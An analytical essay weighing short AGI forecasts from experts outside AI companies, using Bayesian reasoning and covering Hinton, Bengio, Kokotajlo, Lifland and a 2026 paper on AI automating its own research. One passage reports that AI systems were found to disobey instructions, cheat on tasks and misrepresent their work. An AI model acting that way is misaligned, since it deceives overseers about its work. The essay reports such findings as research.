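# Short AGI timelines from experts outside the AI companies: how much weight they deserve

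## The argument from outside experts, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. The heads of the companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expect it within a few years, but they also profit when investors believe them. Much of the public argument has therefore turned to scientists, former officials and other experts who expect AGI soon but do not work for the companies. People disagree about how much these experts' views should sway someone who cannot judge the technical case alone.

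Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, argued in "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready" (14 March 2025) that even excluding everyone who works for an AI company or stands to gain from the outcome, enough credible people expect AGI soon to deserve a serious hearing. A Substack essay, *The Intelligence Landing is Near*, makes the same argument and names such people. Its list starts with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and goes on to economists, mathematicians, national security officials and former employees of the leading AI companies.

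Roose wrote at a time when the heads of AI companies were making confident forecasts about AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in January that his company knew how to build it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably three to five years away" by January. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying the milestone "could come as early as 2026".

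Ten days before the column, Roose's colleague Ezra Klein released an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden administration's special adviser on AI. People from the AI companies and from government kept telling Klein that AGI was about to arrive, within two to three years according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2025). Counted from the interview, that means by some point between March 2027 and March 2028. Klein invited Buchanan partly because he had no connection to an AI lab, according to the programme notes for the New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. The blogger Doug Belshaw, in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*, highlighted Klein's remark to listeners that the big labs were not paying Buchanan to say any of this. Klein was already relying on the idea that Roose made explicit, that a forecast deserves more weight when the forecaster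 has no commercial interest in it.

### The argument step by step

Roose's argument has four premises and a conclusion, and each is open to a different test.

1. People who work for AI companies, or own part of one, have a motive to say that AGI is near. Hardly anyone disputes this. What remains open is how wide the circle of interested people is.
2. Some experts have no such motive. Whether that is true depends on how independent they are, in their money and also in where they get their information.
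3. Those experts know the field well enough for their forecasts to be informative. Past forecasts of AI, scored against what happened, are the natural check.
4. They expect AGI soon. Famous people may hold unusual views, so it takes surveys to find out whether the well-known names are typical of outside experts.
5. So AGI soon is more probable than one would otherwise think. How much more depends on what an expert's opinion adds to the evidence behind it, some of which the reader may have counted already.

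AI companies have a financial motive to predict AGI soon, as the opening premise claims. Barfield points out that such forecasts help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI executives talking about timelines to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco, and recommends turning to forecasters and experts outside the companies. Roose starts from the same point, but a person can follow that advice and reach a longer timeline.

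Company leaders also warn that their own products may be dangerous. *The Intelligence Landing is Near* treats these warnings as a sign of sincerity, because a firm in a race has strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. Kersting reads them as a sales pitch that the technology is so dangerous that only the companies can operate it, and that others will depend on them. Since the warnings are consistent with both readings, there is good reason to look for experts who have no product to sell.

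Company staff may also expect AGI soon for a less cynical reason. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at the University of Cambridge, suggested to AFP that people who think highly of present techniques are more likely to take a job at a company that is betting on them. On this account, nobody is exaggerating. The companies attract people who already believed in short timelines, so the belief's popularity among staff is weak evidence that it is true. If the optimists leave for the companies, those who stay in universities will lean sceptical, so their scepticism also deserves less weight.

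*The Intelligence Landing is Near* makes a common mistake at the fourth premise by conflating experts who predict AGI within a few years with experts who call for safety measures. A scientist may want regulation now because regulation takes decades to get right and AGI would be catastrophic if it came in forty years. A signed warning is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive unless the signatory also gives a date.

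### AGI, timelines and outside experts

People who agree that AGI means something like human-level ability still word the definition differently. CJR describes AGI as able to match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. Klein's programme notes describe a system that can *beat* humans at *almost* any such task. In the interview itself, Buchanan described "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". Because of the word "almost", a system that does everything an office worker does except learn an unfamiliar job over several months might qualify under Buchanan's wording, but it fails under CJR's.

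Other definitions do not measure ability against people. *The AI backlash backlash*, by the technology critic Max Read, quotes a report by The Information on the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft at the time. Under that contract, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, and OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to decide when that had happened. Read told CJR that the deal also let OpenAI break with Microsoft once the board declared AGI, which gave OpenAI a direct interest in how loosely people use the term.

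Suppose an economist is asked both questions in 2026. She thinks OpenAI will have systems capable of earning the $100 billion by 2031, mostly from software that writes code and answers customers. She also thinks no system will be able to do almost every cognitive task a person can do until 2045, because running a laboratory or managing a difficult client will take longer to automate. Asked when AGI will arrive, she can truthfully answer 2031 or 2045, depending on the definition. A journalist could therefore report the same views as a short timeline or a long one.

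Read concludes from this muddle that journalists should drop the term. That goes further than necessary, since a forecast is usable if it comes with a definition. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute either. Klein and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were talking about the same kind of system but disagreed about when it would come. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus called Buchanan's definition reasonable but gave "almost zero chance" of such a system within two to three years.

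A **timeline** is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. Someone might give 10% by 2029, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. The **median**, 2035 in this example, is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A timeline counts as *short* here if its median falls within about ten years of the forecast. Someone who made this forecast in 2026 would therefore have a short timeline, while still giving a 10% chance that AGI is more than four decades away.

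Public statements about timelines rarely come with a probability distribution, and they often describe different parts of one. Amodei's "as early as 2026" is the earliest date he thought possible, while Hassabis's "probably three to five years" is closer to a median. Altman's remark that systems pointing to AGI "are coming into view" gives no date. The three statements therefore shouldn't be counted as forecasts of the same year.

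Buchanan's forecast became similarly unclear. In the excerpt reproduced in the forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. is Coming*, the phrase "two- to three-year time frame" is Klein's. Buchanan himself said that one could "draw the lines on the graph" and say it was coming "pretty soon". Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, took him to mean that *transformative* AI was likely before the end of the decade. The interview therefore left its audience with two deadlines, up to three years apart, and two terms for the predicted technology.

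An **outside expert** is a person with relevant knowledge who neither works for a company that builds frontier AI (the most advanced general systems) nor holds a financial stake in one. Former employees need a separate label because they have inside knowledge but may still own shares or have left over a quarrel. *The Intelligence Landing is Near* labels Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo as former employees of the leading companies but still counts them among its independent experts. For the economists and national security officials on its list, the doubt is about relevant knowledge, since a person can understand labour markets or export controls without knowing how fast AI research will go.

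Buchanan's case shows how hard the definition can be to apply. In March 2025 Klein could fairly present him as an outsider. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* later described him as an adviser to Anthropic. The article is an undated piece of political gossip and gives no start date for the role, so it doesn't prove that he had a stake when he spoke to Klein, but nobody should count him as an outsider today without checking.

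The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes an older connection. Before and during his first White House post, Buchanan belonged to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The foundation Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of the centre's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them. Calling this connection a motive to exaggerate would be a stretch, because it is indirect and includes no payment from Anthropic to Buchanan.

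Buchanan's sources of information matter more for the argument. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said the strongest early technical signal he had seen was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, the regular relation between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance. Amodei wrote it with the team that later founded Anthropic. An official can take no money from AI companies and still have learned what he knows from people who work at them. Marcus makes the point more harshly, writing that the industry has fooled many people in government who lack technical expertise.

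### How far one opinion should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that a piece of evidence calls for. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When an expert announces that AGI is coming soon, the ratio is the probability that such an expert would say so if AGI were near, divided by the probability that they would say so if it were not.

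The inputs in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 20% probability of AGI within ten years, which gives odds of 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25. An outside expert would say "soon" 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If the expert says "soon", the reader's odds double to 0.5, and the new probability is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 33%.

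A chief executive might say the same thing, but his investors want to hear "soon" whether or not it is true. If he would say it 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the reader's probability rises only from 20% to about 21%.

In 1,000 hypothetical worlds, AGI is near in 200 and not near in 800. The expert says "soon" in 160 of the first group and 320 of the second, so AGI is near in a third of the 480 worlds where the expert says it. The executive says it in 190 and 720, so AGI is near in about 21% of the 910 worlds where he says it, barely more than the 20% across all 1,000.

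The executive would almost always forecast near AGI if it were near, but his forecast is nearly worthless as evidence because he would make it 90% of the time even if he were wrong. The weight of the outside expert's forecast likewise depends on the 40%. If that figure were 70%, the ratio would drop to 1.14, and the forecast would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 22%, hardly more than the executive's does. Money could raise the figure, but so could enthusiasm for one's own field, reliance on company researchers for facts, or the sorting of optimists that Ó hÉigeartaigh described. Setting aside interested parties, as Roose does, therefore helps his argument but doesn't complete it.

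If the same outside expert says "not soon", the rule lowers the reader's 20% to about 8%. People who appeal to famous names tend to leave this out, but anyone who updates on Hinton and Bengio should also update on the experts who disagree with them. The starting 20% must also not already include the expert's view, because a reader who reached it partly by reading Hinton, and then raises it because of what Hinton said, counts his opinion twice.

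### What it means to take the forecasts seriously

Roose asked his readers to take the independent voices seriously, and Read quotes him elsewhere complaining of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously". Lee notes in the subtitle of his article that lots of people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asks what that means. The phrase can mean at least three things.

Taking the expert seriously can mean believing the date and planning on AGI arriving in, say, 2028. It can also mean raising one's probability, as the reader in the example did. A person who goes from 20% to 33% has taken the expert seriously and still thinks AGI is twice as likely as not to be more than ten years off. The premises support at most this second meaning. Believing the date would require a likelihood ratio far larger than 2 or a much higher starting probability.

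The last meaning is to prepare for the possibility, whatever one's best guess. Ó hÉigeartaigh used the phrase this way when he told AFP that Altman and Amodei might be too optimistic and AGI might come much later, but that people would put some time into planning for a chance that aliens would land by 2030, or for another giant pandemic. If a 20% chance already justifies planning, the outside expert's contribution doesn't affect whether to start.

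Speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. Klein complained to Buchanan that people announce the most transformative technology in history and then give vague answers when he asks what to do about it. Buchanan called for "intellectual humility" and said one could expect the technology soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. Marcus praised him for admitting uncertainty about the date. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had been uncertain about the response, not about the timing, and Marcus conceded that Klein might well be right.

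Preparing for AGI has drawbacks, and some of them depend on when it arrives. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore what existing AI already does to their citizens. Buchanan defended restricting exports of advanced chips as a "robustly good thing" to do early, before anyone knows what else the technology will require. Marcus counts the same restrictions among the policies that rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is near and that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to it.

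## Outside experts with short timelines, and why their word might count

The best-known outside experts have claimed less than people who cite them often suggest. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt work on the most powerful AI systems, lists their forecasts on its page *Timelines to AGI*. It gives Bengio's range for AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence, and Hinton's as 2028 to 2053, with no probability attached. The page is undated and second-hand, so it shows their past views only roughly and is a poor guide to their current ones.

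Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland publish much more precise forecasts and revise them several times a year. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland, his colleague there, previously researched the robustness of AI systems and held first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Their main milestone is the **automated coder**, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's dates below come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, a news summary of that update.

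Kokotajlo also forecasts an **intelligence explosion**, a sudden acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most of the research themselves. He now expects one in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

| Expert | Present and past employers | Milestone | Latest date | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto, Vector Institute; formerly Google | AGI or superintelligence | 2028 to 2053, according to PauseAI | "At least" 2070 |
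| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal, Mila, LawZero | AGI or superintelligence | 2028 to 2043 (90% interval), according to PauseAI | Decades away or more |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project; formerly OpenAI | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 in April 2026, from the AI Futures Project | Late 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | As above | Intelligence explosion | 2027, as of November 2026, according to Mother Jones | Median of 2027 in mid-2024, then 2028 in April 2025 |
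| Eli Lifland | AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 in April 2026, according to AI Productivity | Early 2032 |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, is often mentioned alongside these people. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing where a naive reading of the evidence leads, not giving her own forecast, so she has no row in the table.

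### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton helped develop neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of a vast number of connections. For most of his career he thought machines as capable as people were far off. When he left Google in the spring of 2023, he told interviewers he had thought they were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

Language models had surprised him. One of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of whether a machine was becoming intelligent. He had also come to suspect that digital systems have a better way of learning than brains do. A thousand copies of one model can each study something different and then pool the results by sharing their connection strengths, while people can only explain what they have learned to each other, slowly and in words.

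The second of these reasons explains why a digital mind might overtake a human one, but not how soon. Hinton's date therefore rests mainly on his surprise at the pace of progress. In a May 2023 post, he estimated five to 20 years, but said he had little confidence in that range. It runs from 2028 to 2043, so PauseAI's upper limit for him is ten years later than the one in his post.

Bengio changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. PauseAI quotes him asking himself, "And what if it was, indeed, just a few years?" His interval of 2028 to 2043 is also five to 20 years from 2023.

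Bengio's range doesn't clearly amount to a short timeline, because it doesn't show how he spread the probability within it. If he spread it evenly around the middle, his median was 2035 or 2036, which is 12 or 13 years after he gave the range and just outside the ten-year limit. If he put more weight on the early years, his median could have been 2032, which is within the limit.

Bengio's 2023 range, a 90% interval starting in 2028, implies that he thought AGI before then was unlikely. The interval leaves 10% outside it, by convention split equally between the two sides, so on that reading he put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 5%. The people who told Ezra Klein in early 2025 to expect AGI within two or three years were predicting something Bengio had given about that chance two years earlier. He may well have changed his estimate since then, given how much has happened, but the 2023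 range doesn't support a forecast of AGI by 2028.

The early end of the range worried both men. A scientist who used to think a technology would not arrive in his lifetime, and now sees a real chance of it within five years, has good reason to speak up even if his best guess is still 15 years. Newspapers tend to report such warnings as predictions that AGI is imminent.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland revise in both directions

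Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing, period by period, how AI systems might take over AI research and quickly surpass human ability. Its title has led many readers to think he predicted AGI in 2027 and later backed down.

The group began writing the scenario in the summer of 2024. Its dates were then close to Kokotajlo's own median, as Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The group kept the 2027 story because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 the most likely single year and also, according to the post, because changing it would have been annoying.

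The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. Forecasts of AI often have this shape, because an event can't come before today but can come arbitrarily late. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

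The dates then slipped further. At the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. This delay was bigger than it looks, because automating a company's programming is a step toward automating its research, and he had previously given an earlier date for automating the research.

News coverage misreported the change so badly that the group published a correction on 27 January 2026, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". According to Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy, the shifts were gradual, and the group changed its public forecasting model to open with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's, to reduce confusion about whose forecast it showed. Articles that still give 2034 as Kokotajlo's date for AGI repeat an older forecast of a different milestone.

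In the following months the forecast dates became earlier again. The update of 2 April 2026 brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter again and that they felt somewhat more confident, mostly because they had found ways to estimate the date besides METR's measurements. On 10 November the AI Futures Project said in the title of another update that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 "After All".

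None of these dates is for AGI as most people use the word. A company could have an automated coder and still need its staff to decide what to build, negotiate with suppliers and deal with customers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that automated coding would speed up the research that leads to AGI, so they expect AGI to follow soon after. Someone could accept their date for the coder but reject this reasoning and still expect AGI to take decades.

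The November change rested largely on one report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI development, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was already going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of its own models. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders cannot check the finding, and Cotra, a METR researcher, agreed that the debate needs much more concrete evidence.

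Other people who take short timelines seriously thought the group had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He is equally critical of people who needed the METR report to change their minds, since the companies had been describing their internal pace for months.

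His complaint suggests a useful test of any forecaster. Someone who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecast, because if they could, they should revise it now. Someone whose dates always move earlier, or always move later, is reacting too slowly. Kokotajlo's have gone from 2027 to 2028, then later still, then back to 2027, which looks like honest updating. These revisions also show how imprecise the dates are. His median for the automated coder moved by about 18 months in one quarter, so the difference between 2027 and 2029 is too small to plan around.

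### The paper of September 2026

Hinton and Bengio's latest joint statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated 28 September 2026 and written with 20 others. They ask what happens if AI systems take over the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D, "and possibly all of it", within a few years, and that governments should urgently prepare for what might follow.

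Much of their evidence that automation is under way comes from the AI companies. Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI was doing 1% of the company's R&D on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only from a distance, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues also report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

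The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add still more. Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in a day, and a model generates about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people who do this work at the leading companies now. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems.

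A workforce of millions doesn't guarantee an explosion, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The paper's supplement models the contest between the two effects with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software means more or better researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, and progress slows if λ is smaller. The paper calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*, so an explosion needs *r* above 1.

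Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of advances at today's pace takes about five weeks.

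Newspapers reported the five-week figure. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), an article on a Hungarian science site, puts it near the top of its account of the findings, with the condition that full automation comes first. That condition is essential because the 17 months start only once AI does all AI research, and the calculation doesn't estimate when that will happen. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays as high as the estimates and that nothing else slows progress.

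The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the interval includes values below 1. If λ were 0.9 and β were 1, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last and the explosion would die out. Chan and colleagues suspect the estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on the extra computing power. They also give reasons why the true value could be higher, including that the estimates leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training.

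They list further obstacles. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. They also write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, though newer systems are probably getting close.

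The closest thing to a date is a remark that "some tentative extrapolations" have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. A note bases this on METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, AI systems can complete. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. At the faster rate, it would double seven times in the 21 months from September 2026 to June 2028. A system that could handle an eight-hour task at the start would then handle one of about 1,000 hours at the end, or roughly six months of full-time work. At the older rate, the length would double only three times, reaching 64 hours, or less than two working weeks. The mid-2028 date therefore depends almost entirely on the recent speed-up continuing.

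Even if it does continue, a system that completes months-long projects isn't necessarily AGI. The paper's strongest statement about timing is that full automation of AI R&D within the next few years "should be taken seriously". GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, is more cautious in its summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, attributing the possibility to "some experts". Hinton gave no date when he posted about the paper on 3 October. He wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old but that many researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

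Hinton and Bengio wrote the paper with people who work for AI companies, so it isn't the work of outsiders. Jakub Pachocki works for OpenAI, Jack Clark for Anthropic and Eric Horvitz for Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations. Qubit describes another author, Dawn Song, as a vice-president for AI research at Meta, while the paper gives only her post at Berkeley. Qubit adds that the authors speak for themselves and not for their employers, but that doesn't remove a financial interest.

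All 22 authors also had to accept the text. Someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance could sign a sentence saying it "could" happen, and so could someone who gives it 80%. The paper is good evidence that the subject has become respectable among eminent computer scientists, who a few years ago mostly left it to science fiction and philosophy. It is much weaker evidence of what Hinton or Bengio believes about the date, and it shouldn't count as two more short timelines.

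### Why their word might count

These experts understand the technology. Hinton and Bengio developed methods that today's systems depend on, and Kokotajlo has seen from inside how a leading company works. Most readers can't tell whether a new model is a step towards AGI or a better version of an old technique, but people who have built such systems at least have a chance. Building a technology is a different skill from predicting its progress, though. If AGI does arrive by 2040, Hinton will have been badly wrong about the date for most of his career, despite knowing the subject as well as anyone alive.

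A better reason to listen is that some of them gave something up, or risked doing so, to speak freely. People generally give extra credit to statements that go against the speaker's own interests, because few people would make them without believing them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. At the time, he could have lost shares that made up most of his family's wealth by refusing, although OpenAI later said it would not take departing employees' shares away. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company.

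A sacrifice like this affects the likelihood ratio by lowering the probability that the person would say "soon" without meaning it. That probability may be 90% for a chief executive with investors to please, but it must be far lower for someone who stands to lose most of his savings. However, the sacrifice can establish only sincerity. The ratio also has to allow for honest mistakes, which a sacrifice doesn't make less likely.

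Hinton's warning that AI may be dangerous deserves extra credit as testimony against interest, because it calls the value of his life's work into question. That credit doesn't extend to his timeline. When he says that AI will soon match or exceed human intelligence, he is predicting that the methods he championed for decades, often against the prevailing opinion, will succeed completely, which is a flattering thing for him to believe.

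Kokotajlo's case is stronger on this point. A person who thought AGI was 40 years away would have little reason to risk a fortune to be free to criticise one company's preparations for it. His choice makes sense mainly if he thought AGI might come while OpenAI's conduct still mattered, so the sacrifice is some evidence about his timeline as well as his sincerity.

Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds, and people who do that are usually more persuasive than those who have said the same thing for 30 years. People who have always believed that AGI is close will see any new system as confirmation, but a person who thought it was 50 years away probably needed strong evidence to change that view.

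Famous examples of experts who switched to short timelines are weak evidence that AGI is near, because they don't show what share of experts switched. Suppose 1,000 experts once had long timelines. If AGI is near, 150 of them change their minds, and if it isn't, 50 do, because some people will always be carried away by an impressive product. Picking one of the 1,000 at random and finding that they had changed their mind would favor AGI being near by a likelihood ratio of 3. But a journalist who needs ten converts for an article can find them easily in either case, so the existence of ten is almost no evidence. Many outside experts still have long timelines.

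The last argument is that these experts reached similar dates in different ways. Hinton compared digital machines with brains, Bengio reacted to what ChatGPT could do, and Kokotajlo and Lifland built a quantitative model. Such agreement can be strong evidence. If three experts reached their views independently and each view has a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 8, and a reader who began at 20% should move to 67%.

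Hinton's range covers 25 years, so it would overlap with nearly any forecast short of outright dismissal. The narrow dates come from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work together and are forecasting a different milestone. The forecasts have also come to share more of their evidence over time. The mid-2028 remark in the paper that Hinton and Bengio signed rests on METR's measurements, and its supporting note refers readers to *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project built its original model on the same measurements. The three ratios therefore shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent, even setting aside any shared funders or friends.

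Even so, the case gives good grounds for thinking that these forecasts are sincere and informed, and that a wish for profit doesn't explain them. Short timelines shouldn't be dismissed as company marketing, at least when they come from these four people.

Sceptics reply that people can have reasons other than money to exaggerate. A forecast of AGI in two years brings far more interviews, invitations and attention than a forecast of AGI in 40 years. People who want governments to restrain AI have another motive, since a nearby date makes action feel urgent. PauseAI, which collected the ranges for Hinton and Bengio, tells its readers to act as if AGI could come within months, far sooner than either man's range suggests. The AI Futures Project published a proposal for governing AI on the same day as its November forecast. Mother Jones also points out that the wider AI safety world is small.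 Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board.

The objection has force, but many people join a cause because they already believe in the danger, just as optimists about current techniques join the companies. Their activism then results from their forecast and doesn't explain it. A sceptic who wins a large audience by calling AI a bubble also has a motive to seek attention, and that alone isn't a reason to dismiss his arguments.

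Kokotajlo's record also fits badly with the idea that he chooses dates to suit a campaign. A campaigner would have had good reason to keep 2027, which was in the title of his best-known work. Kokotajlo moved his median later before the scenario came out and again afterwards, while newspapers reported a retreat, and his group has published a grading of its own predictions. His latest forecast can also be checked soon. It will be wrong if 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, whereas Hinton's range runs to the middle of the century.

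## Why critics give such forecasts little weight

In the week of the Buchanan interview, Max Read wrote that AI insiders like those Klein had been hearing from "have been whispering stuff like this for years" and that even the smartest people in the industry have little credibility on timelines. His complaint is about accuracy, since a person who sincerely expects AGI in two years may have believed it was two years away for most of a decade.

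Read uses the technology to transcribe audio and grants that newer models are more dependable than those of 2022, but he thinks impressive-looking output leads people to overrate them. He quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who says that chatbots first dazzled people with their fluency and research tools later did so with ten-page reports, which are hard to fact-check. Experts may be open to the same effect. Hinton was impressed by a model's explanation of a joke, but the model may have explained it fluently without understanding it.

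Read told CJR he would like a prominent believer in AI to explain why cryptocurrency never delivered what its promoters promised, and why anyone should trust the same industry about AI. He partly answers this in his own essay, where he notes that many people with no stake in AI have found it useful in their work.

His objection fits company insiders much better than it fits Hinton and Bengio. Until 2023 both thought AGI was decades away, so they have not been announcing its arrival every year. The objection applies to them only to the extent that they now rely on insiders to judge progress.

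Narayanan made a similar objection in December 2024 in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay with Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor. In a passage reproduced by the blogger jsr6720 in *AI Hype machine*, they say that industry leaders have a poor record of predicting AI, and give Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as an example. They argue that while OpenAI needed money, he had a reason to say that bigger models would keep getting better. He later said that this approach was running out of data, but by then he ran a start-up with far less capital than its rivals and had a reason to say so.

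The same essay argued that insiders' technical knowledge doesn't entitle them to extra weight, because universities have as much AI expertise as companies. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, asked what the basis for this claim was. If the claim is true, it helps Kevin Roose's argument, which depends on some outsiders understanding the field as well as company staff do.

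### Forecasting something that has never happened

Critics have made their fullest case against a different forecast, the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction.

A forecaster can estimate how likely an event is by counting similar past cases, which are called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and the choice matters more when the event is less like anything that came before. Two insurers using different data might reach estimates that differ by 20%. No country has ever left the euro, so a forecaster estimating the chance of an exit might look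 at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes, and get a different answer from each. For extinction by AI, no past cases are similar enough to make a useful reference class.

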